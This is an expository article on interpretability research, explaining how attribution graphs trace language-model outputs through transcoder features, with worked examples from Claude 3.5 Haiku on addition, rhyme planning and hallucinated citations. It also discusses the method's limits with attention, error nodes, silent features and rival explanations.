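A toy graph for the prompt "The Colosseum is in", with invented numbers, has three nodes: a "Colosseum" feature with an activation of 3, a "Rome" feature with a threshold of 1, and the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris".

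| Edge (invented numbers) | Source activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colosseum" → "Rome" feature | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "Colosseum" → logit difference | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "Rome" feature → logit difference | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The "Rome" feature receives 2.4, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 2.4. The logit difference is 0.6 + 3.6 = 4.2. Removing the "Rome" feature would reduce the difference to 0.6. Removing the "Colosseum" feature would reduce it to 0, because the "Rome" feature depends on "Colosseum", even though the direct edge from "Colosseum" to the output is only 0.6.

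The graph describes the run it came from and may not hold for large changes. If the "Colosseum" activation fell from 3 to 0.75, a quarter of its value, the "Rome" feature would receive an input of 0.6 and become inactive. The logit difference would then drop from 4.2 to 0.15, rather than to 1.05, a quarter of its value.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output through every possible path. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $M$ is the table of these scaled edges, the total influence over paths of all lengths is

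$$B=M+M^2+M^3+\dots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$$

In the toy graph, the output gets 14% of its input directly from "Colosseum" and 86% from the "Rome" feature, which gets all of its input from "Colosseum". The influence of "Colosseum" on the output is therefore 0.14 + 0.86 × 1 = 1, and the influence of the "Rome" feature is 0.86.

By default, the researchers keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by about 20%. They acknowledge that these cut-offs are arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, while the default of 80% left 55. The calculation ignores signs, so pruning can also keep features that pushed against the output.

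In a review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that it works better to simplify the graph partly during training and partly by pruning. They recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra features.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the investigator groups similar ones by hand into *supernodes*. For example, a research model smaller than Haiku completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for this completion and all three fed the same later features. The "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" supernodes each promoted features for outputting that word's first letter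 in the right place.

The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Grouping makes the graph readable, but it is also the step where an investigator's expectations can most easily shape the result.

### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph comes from a copy of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change a supernode's activations in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They usually reverse the sign of the activations, because setting them to zero often has too little effect. One likely reason is that a supernode captures only part of the mechanism.

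A CLT feature is harder to test because it writes to many layers. What it writes at layer 2 may already contribute to what appears at layer 3, so changing both layers could count its effect twice. In *constrained patching*, the researchers calculate the altered block outputs once for a range of layers, hold them fixed, and run the model normally from the end of that range. They also keep the original attention weights.

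Some of the graph's predictions are bound to come true. If the graph shows feature A raising B, B raising C, and C raising the final token, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, because the edge and the experiment use the same arithmetic. The real test is whether C and the token then fall. In their first case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output, which makes success more likely. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, and they regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

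### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph for this answer contains several paths that run in parallel.

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path deals only with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths deal with approximate size, and on one of them, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Neither kind of path contains the answer, but 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The paths join in features for sums ending in 95, without any step in the graph that resembles carrying the 1. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

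The interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing the "ends in 6" or "ends in 9" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse.

The model's answers were less tidy, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into them. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as it might if it had added 9 and 9 and kept the 8 from 18. By that explanation, it should have added 6 and 6 and answered 92 when the "ends in 9" features were suppressed, but it answered 91.

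The experiment is evidence that the model computes the last digit on a separate path, since the tens digit stayed the same both times. It doesn't show what the model calculates when one of the two digits is missing. Reversing the sign of a feature's activation also creates a state that the CLT never produces, so there may be no meaningful calculation in that case.

A different experiment gives stronger evidence for the lookup features. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also fires on citations to the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998, as expected from the lookup table, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. They found that the feature for 6 and 9 also fires in tables of costs and astronomical measurements where the next number should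 end in 5.

A graph of this kind shows how the model added these two numbers, not how it adds in general. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an "execution trace", a record of what a program did on one input. To look beyond a single sum, Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights between all features active on at least ten of the 10,000 additions they had used to check the feature labels. They found the same arrangement, in which features for the input numbers feed lookup features, and those feed features for the sum.

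### From one token to a string

An attribution graph explains one token, so an answer of 500 tokens has 500 graphs. In the graph for token 300, the preceding 299 tokens are all inputs, even though the model may have written most of them. If the path leads back to a word the model wrote, explaining why it wrote that word takes another graph.

Several words can also share a cause that comes before all of them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the most likely token at each step. Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the graph for "rabbit" to show improvisation, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the end of the line.

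An important part of the path ran through the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for words that rhyme with "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these endings then fed features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the line.

The researchers made a separate graph for "like", three words before "rabbit". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, so the planned ending was one of the causes of an earlier word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.

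To check the location, the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word was affected only when they intervened at the line break. They then took 25 random poems and inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, and it usually wrote a line that fit the word. In a poem about boxes of books, for instance, it described shelves as "vibrant and green". One of the printed examples for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature carries some of the word's meaning.

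The 70% measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers insert, not how often it plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the CLT lacked the right features or the model had not planned. The evidence for planning is much stronger for the carrot couplet, because the graphs for two different words led to the same features and changing those features altered the line.

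The first token at which two strings differ is the right place to start a graph explaining why a model wrote one rather than the other, but the cause may be much earlier. In the couplet, a graph for "like" leads back to the plan at the line break. An investigator who looked only at "rabbit" would find the same plan but miss its effect on the middle of the line. For a long answer, the investigator therefore has to choose which few tokens to trace, and the method gives little help with that choice.

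The poem and the sum are also examples where tracing worked well. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What outsiders can trace

Tracing Claude requires weights that Anthropic has not published. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for tracing open models, built by participants in its fellowship programme. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library calculates, prunes and displays a graph for any prompt, and how users can test the graph by changing features. People who don't program can do this on the website Neuronpedia, which offered Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B in 2025.

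A user needs transcoders for the model in question. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the page for a package published from a copy of the library, lists the following ready-made sets:

| Model | Size (parameters) | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
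| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

All of these are small next to the largest open models of 2026, such as Kimi K3. Most of the larger models have only per-layer transcoders, which perform somewhat worse than CLTs, though not dramatically, according to the review by the five organisations.

With ready-made transcoders, making a graph takes little computing power. Gemma-2 2B runs on a free Google Colab processor with 15 GB of memory, and Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB for larger models. They reproduced one of the Haiku results in Gemma-2 2B, which named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included a "Texas" step. When they reversed and strengthened the "Texas" features and added "California" features at ten times their normal activation, Sacramento became the most likely answer at 30%, while Austin fell from 44% to 9%.

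Their library can also trace the difference between two logits instead of a single logit, so readers can use a graph to investigate why a model produced one token rather than a chosen alternative.

Training new transcoders takes much more computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre processor, and that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. Training takes this long mainly because every feature needs an output vector for each later layer.

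In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that makes this easier for academic groups. They trained a CLT for Llama-3.2 1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours, using a machine with eight H100s. They compressed the saved activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They note that companies such as Anthropic have not released their training software.

### Successors

The main extensions try to explain attention, which the original graphs take as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains a head's score for a pair of positions in terms of features. Before the scores become weights, each one is a product of the activations at the two positions, so if each activation is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features. The paper also calculates how much each head contributed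 to each edge.

Counting the possible chains of attention heads between two distant transcoder features is impractical, so one method instead uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to one attention step. However, influences through the feed-forward blocks are then no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for very small changes to the activations on that prompt.

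Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents another approach, the "Complete Replacement Models" of the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. These models add readable nodes for attention to the transcoder features. Neuronpedia can make graphs with both for Qwen3-1.7B.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model to use fewer attention connections. After this training, explaining 90% of an average edge in GPT-2 took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. This helps people who can choose which model to run, but it can't explain an output that the unmodified model has already produced.

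Work on the transcoders themselves has brought smaller gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the layers share a fixed total of 360 active features per token, so some layers can use more than others. Across 100 prompts, the share of influence that reached the output without passing through an error node was 0.04 higher than when every layer had the same number of active features.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses the graph to explain only the difference between a base model and a version trained to reason step by step. When the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered its answer, the largest contributions came from features that promote such words and were added by the reasoning training. Earlier uses of similar words in the text also contributed, apparently through the base model's tendency to repeat patterns.

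*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces back from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations, instead of from an output token. An investigator could use this to explain something that happened inside the model, such as which parts of a prompt led it to represent that it was being tested even though it never wrote that it was.

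## What does a trace leave out, and could another fit as well?

Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. All their published examples, including the sum and the rhyming couplet, come from that quarter. They write that even in these cases, their findings capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Several kinds of failure follow directly from the simplifications that make a graph possible, the first of which is taking attention as given.

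### Attention

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and offered three options, (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B". The graph for that token leads back to the letter "B" in the list of options and to a feature that fires on the text after "(b)". It contains no step that identifies 1945 as the right year. A model that always picked the second option could have produced a similar graph.

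The choice took place in the attention heads. At the last position, some heads attended to option B more than to the other options and copied its letter. The graph shows that the letter was copied to the last position, but not why those heads attended more to option B.

The same thing happens with much simpler text. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally". Elhage and colleagues had fully explained this kind of copying in their toy model, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their own method is arguably a step backwards here.

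Kamath and colleagues re-examined both prompts using their method for splitting a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. On the World War II question, the heads that carried the "B" responded to "correct answer" features on option B. These heads tended to attend to such features anyway, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, the model's answer changed.

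That still does not explain what activated "correct answer" on 1945. The graph shows contributions from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for the end of the war in the question, but error nodes hide the rest of the path. The method explains how the model turned a recognised answer into a letter, but explains little of how the model recognised it.

Attention can also be the only place where two computations differ. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model used the expected method of recalling "yellow" and comparing it with the colour in the question. In both cases, the features that led to the answer received input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", which did not explain the opposite answers. The difference was in which attention heads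 carried that input. One set attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another did so when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads flipped the answer to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

The method explains each attention score separately, but the attention weights depend on all the scores together. Suppose a head gives option B a score of 2 and the other two options 0. After softmax, B gets 79% of the attention. If option A's score also rises to 2, B's share falls to 47%, although B's own score has not changed. To explain why a head attended to B, an investigator may therefore need to know why A scored so low. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that mattered.

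### Tracing attention from a single run

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which works on the weights after softmax and so takes this competition into account. The method builds on an earlier version in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). ACC++ needs one run of the original model, with no transcoders and no second prompt to compare against.

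Before softmax, a head's score for attending from position $d$ to position $s$ is

$$A'_{ds}=x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k (x_d^{\top}u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top}x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $\Omega$ is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side splits this matrix into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. A head can only respond to what earlier components wrote along these directions. ACC++ uses this to work backwards:

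1. It picks a head that affected the output and a pair of positions between which that head attended.
2. It splits the stream at each position into the outputs of earlier components, and splits each output along the head's directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate "signal".
3. It ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients, and removes them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold.
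4. It repeats the procedure for any attention heads that wrote the removed signals.

This method gave graphs for Gemma-2 2B averaging 87 nodes and 215 edges on sentences like the one in which John gives a book to Mary, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the earlier version. A language model then described each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a second test checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The largest model had the lowest figure, which is discouraging, but three models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

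Franco and colleagues choose the threshold by a rule of thumb and regard the descriptions as suggestive. More basically, ACC++ cannot trace back through feed-forward blocks. It can show that a block wrote the signal that drew a head's attention, but not what led the block to write it. If a feed-forward block recalled the date of the war's end, ACC++ would trace Haiku's "B" back only as far as that block. Transcoder graphs have the opposite gap, since they trace through feed-forward blocks but don't show what drew a head's attention.

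*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes another approach, which identifies the features an attention head compares and then calculates how much each contributes to the attention score. The calculation also shows how much of the score these features leave unexplained, which is useful to know before relying on such an explanation.

### Error nodes

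In transcoder graphs, the unexplained part appears as error nodes, which can dominate the graph on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and random capitals, to write an office macro that searches for passwords and sends them elsewhere. Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active where the reply began, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request.

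The transcoder learned its features from ordinary text, so it may fail on exactly the unusual prompts that need explaining. The neuron descriptions that testingthewaters questioned may fail in the same way. Adding features helps, but with diminishing returns. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had three times as many features, but its error was 21.7%.

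Small errors add up along a path. If 80% of every node's input is explained, 64% is explained after two steps back and 41% after four. Ameisen and colleagues measure this loss with two scores. *Completeness* is the share of the input to a graph's important nodes that comes from something other than error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace back to the words of the prompt. For the text "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder gave a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Transcoders trained separately for each layer scored nearly as well on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement, probably in large part because their paths are longer.

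Error nodes also limit attempts to account for attention. Kamath and colleagues tried adding learned substitutes for the attention layers to the graph, but errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the result, so they chose sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead. In the joint review by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes are in many cases too common for anyone to trace the important circuit.

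### Features that stayed silent

A graph shows only active features, which keeps it small. But a model may give an answer because something switched off a feature that would have prevented it. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 gets +3 from one source and −4 from another. Its total is −1, so it stays inactive, and neither the feature nor the negative edge that suppressed it appears in the graph. Haiku's "can't answer" features are a real example, since features for familiar names can suppress them.

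An investigator who suspects that a particular silent feature matters can add it to the graph. Finding one without a suspicion is much harder, because nearly all of the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder are silent on any given token. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active on at least one of the two. This works if the investigator can think of the right comparison. They also suggest ablating active features one at a time to see which silent ones become active, which limits the search to features "one ablation away" from being active.

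Looking at connections across many prompts does not solve the problem. Researchers filter out strong weights between features that are never active together by favoring pairs that are. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two will also never be active together, so the filter discards the connection that keeps the second feature inactive.

### How closely the copy follows the original

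All of this assumes that the parts a graph does show match what the original model did. Ameisen and colleagues tested this assumption on their 18-layer model in several ways.

In the most demanding test, the copy with the largest transcoder ran without any correction for its errors, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The prompts were short passages from a public dataset, chosen so that the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered the score. Because the selection also left out the model's mistakes, the test doesn't cover wrong answers, which are often the ones that need explaining. Mismatches show how much the features miss, but they don't invalidate any particular graph, since graphs include the errors.

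Another test measured how well the graph predicts the effects of removing a feature. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature in the graph, measured how much every later feature's activation changed in the original model, and compared these changes with the influence calculated from the graph. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.72. That is a good result for a tool that suggests hypotheses. However, the comparison ignores signs, so it would not reveal cases where the graph shows one feature increasing another's activation when it actually decreases it. Some of the agreement is also automatic, as in the steering experiments.

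The third test made the same change to the local copy and the original model, with attention fixed in both, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer. Errors in the size of the response grew faster than errors in its direction, and larger transcoders had worse size errors. The researchers suspect this is because the copy holds the normalisation fixed, while in the original model it changes with the stream.

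A single edge between nearby layers is therefore better supported than a chain that crosses most of the model. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level. Their successful steering experiments are consistent with this, because they usually changed groups of features at once and checked whether the output moved in the expected direction.

None of these scores applies to the simplified diagrams that most readers see. The researchers leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as those indicating that the prompt is a maths problem, and they deliberately don't measure how much of the output the remaining features explain.

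### Several explanations for one behaviour

Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could reproduce every activation perfectly on all its training text and still have learned a function that gives different results from the original on other inputs. This raises the question of whether the usual tests could ever single out one explanation.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than one explanation could fit, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers isolated every possible subset of its neurons and connections and ran each one separately. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, the researchers then looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate,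 such as AND or OR, so that the labels fitted the activations from one layer to the next. Each circuit had about 536 valid sets of labels on average, making 45,543 explanations in total.

One neuron can have two correct labels. Suppose its activation is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. The neuron computes OR if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only values above 1.5 count. With two such neurons, an investigator could label either one OR and the other AND. Both labelings account for XOR, which is true when OR is true and AND is false.

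Causal tests did not remove the ambiguity. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They replaced those values with ones from another input, in both the network and the algorithm, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to intermediate values that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

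The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

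These totals overstate how many different ideas there are, since two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count separately. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either, and they ask why one extra node should rule out an entirely different account. They acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but think anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale has to show why. Their results suggest that language models should have more explanations because they are far larger, but fewer because they use the same neurons for a huge number of tasks.

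#### Rival accounts of real language models

Researchers have described how language models add numbers in two different ways. Attribution graphs for addition contain "lookup table" features for pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9. Other researchers have presented evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into separate features, because their training rewards preserving the information but not the geometry.

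The two accounts may describe one process. If the last digits are ten points around a circle, adding 9 to 6 means moving nine points on from 6, which leads to 5. A lookup feature for 6 and 9 would then be one entry in a list of all such moves. Both accounts give the right last digit for every sum, but they suggest the model learned different things.

A team at Goodfire examined how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Their explanation, based on transcoder features, differed somewhat from that of an earlier study of the same task. Many of the features responded only to a narrow range of years, which the team thinks is probably a result of how transcoders learn. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

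Different methods also sometimes agree. *ADAG* (2026) notes that two separate studies found very similar circuits for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. One study used transcoder features in Claude Haiku, and the other used neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In both, the model first retrieved Texas and then Austin. Agreement between such different units is good evidence for these two steps, but not for any particular feature within them.

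Two accounts of an output can also both be true. Haiku's graph for the Dallas prompt contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the path through "Texas". Saying that the model reasoned in two steps would describe part of what happened, and so would saying that it had memorised the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths like these on almost every prompt they investigated.

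For a given transcoder and prompt, a formula determines every edge, so there is only one unpruned graph. Alternatives come from choices made before and after that calculation, such as which transcoder to train and which features to group together. Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations need not matter if an explanation only has to predict behaviour or make it controllable. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. For someone who only wants to know whether removing the "Texas" features will change the answer, two graphs that make the same prediction about this are equally good. The choice between them matters if their predictions differ on the next prompt. For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests, such as requiring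 a justification for every component an explanation leaves out.

### Training a model to be explained

Some researchers conclude that explanations should be part of a model's design. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue, citing Méloux and colleagues, that tools applied after training share a structural weakness because nobody trained the model to make their explanations valid. The paper's survey of earlier work also covers the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data equally well. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues would have training settle in advance which of many possible explanations is right.

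Their model, Steerling-8B, has an extra layer of named concepts between the transformer and the logits. The researchers built a list of over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and an unnamed remainder. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similarly sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept layer imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale.

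This shows much more clearly which concepts raised a word's score. Direct logit attribution also divides a logit exactly, but among components that are harder to name. The transformer below the concept layer still computes which concepts apply, so if Steerling-8B activated the wrong one, an investigator asking why would again have to choose between circuits. The approach also cannot help explain an output that another model has already produced.

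### From one prompt to similar ones

An explanation of one output would be more useful if it also held for similar prompts. Franco and colleagues tested this on sentences like the one about John and Mary, using 15 wordings and two orders of names. In one order, the right answer is the second name mentioned, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". In the other, it is the first, as in "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". They traced each prompt separately and measured what share of their connections the circuits had in common.

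There was no single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear clusters, one for each order of names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more, smaller clusters that corresponded to differences in wording. A trace of one sentence in GPT-2 may therefore be quite informative about another with the same order of names, but a trace in Pythia may no longer apply if "Then" is replaced with "While".

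The two GPT-2 circuits share many components. The same attention head copies the right name to the output in both, but it uses different signals to find that name. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, the head relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. A list of important heads would not show this difference, which may also help explain why Miller and colleagues found that scores for the standard GPT-2 circuit varied so widely from sentence to sentence.

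Franco and colleagues repeated the comparison in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of names and then by language, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits. Differences between circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with differences in syntax and 0.88 with distance in the languages' family tree, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

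Comparisons like these can make circuits look more different than they are. ACC++ treats two connections as different if they use different directions, even when both do the same job. Feature splitting causes a similar problem for transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the overlap they find between prompts as a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a check that takes less work for an investigator who starts with a single graph. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts with the same structure but different content. A feature that stays active when Dallas is replaced with another city probably relates to the form of the sentence, while one that becomes inactive probably relates to Dallas.

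Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the models answered correctly. When GPT-2 picks the wrong name, it might be using one of the same two circuits with a weaker signal, or it might be using something else. An investigator would have to trace the mistake to find out.

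## Does finding where an output went wrong explain why?

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

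The Anthropic team that traced Haiku's rhyming couplet also traced this mistake. "Why did Haiku make up an answer?" can mean at least five things:

| Question | What it asks about the invented answer |
|---|---|
| Localisation | Which components, at which token, did the answer depend on? |
| Mechanism | By what steps did those components produce it? |
| Dependence | What change in the prompt would have changed the answer? |
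| Origin | What in the model's training gave it this tendency? |
| Reasons | If Haiku literally chose to answer, what was its reason? |

### The invented paper

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires finding a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Here we can ask why Haiku named a paper instead of declining, or why it named this paper instead of one that Karpathy wrote. The researchers traced only the decision to answer. They thought the title was a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for work on deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in that field.

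This choice of contrast determines where to look. Haiku's reply began "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", while its refusals usually begin with "I", so the two replies diverge at the first token. Haiku had not yet written anything false at that point, so an investigator who started from the first false word would start after the replies had already diverged.

The trace at that token shows a circuit for declining to answer. Features that respond to any conversation between a person and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so Haiku declines by default. "Unknown name" features strengthen this tendency. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress both groups. On a question about Michael Jordan's sport, this suppression weakens the "can't answer" features enough for Haiku to say "Basketball". None of the "known answer" features was active on the Batson question,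 but several were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan, and Haiku answered.

The team tested this by changing the features. When they strongly inhibited the "known answer" features on the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batson question, Haiku invented a paper. But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline, and the changes that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. The team concluded that the circuit is only part of the explanation. Another group, using sparse autoencoders, found that directions for unknown names also suppress the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name. An attribution graph would miss this effect because it holds attention fixed.

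Nothing in this circuit malfunctioned. The "known answer" features did the same thing for Karpathy as for Jordan. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. The circuit describes the procedure. To see why the output was a mistake, we also need to know that the procedure was supposed to compute whether Haiku could name a paper by this person. The procedure seems to have relied on whether the name was familiar, which is usually a good guide but wasn't here.

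Changing the prompt can test what an answer depended on. According to the philosopher James Woodward, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must not affect the second by any other route. Replacing "Andrej Karpathy" with "Josh Batson" changed the answer, so the answer depended on the name. This doesn't show that the name's familiarity mattered, because the two names also differ in length, in their tokens and in the topics they suggest. Testing that would require many names that differ in familiarity but are otherwise similar. The trace suggests this experiment, but anyone who can send prompts to the model could run it.

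According to the team, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, rewards plausible guesses, and later training as an assistant teaches the model to decline. Haiku continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but declined to answer when asked about the same unknown person in a conversation. The comparison supports the team's explanation, but the graph doesn't show which training examples produced the "can't answer" features.

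Daniel Dennett argued that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this reliably predicts its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. From this stance, Haiku's reason for answering could equally be that it believed it knew a paper by Karpathy or that it believed it knew who Karpathy was. The features fit both descriptions.

The trace shows where the model made the decision and explains part of the mechanism. It also gives a hypothesis about what the output depends on, but it provides little evidence about how the mechanism arose or the reasons for the output.

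### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Locating a behaviour does not necessarily show how to change it. Meng and colleagues roughly assumed that it did when they used causal tracing, which restores activations in a corrupted run, to choose where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes one matrix in one feed-forward block to make a model give a new answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME at nine different layers to replace the right answer with a false one. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

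$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

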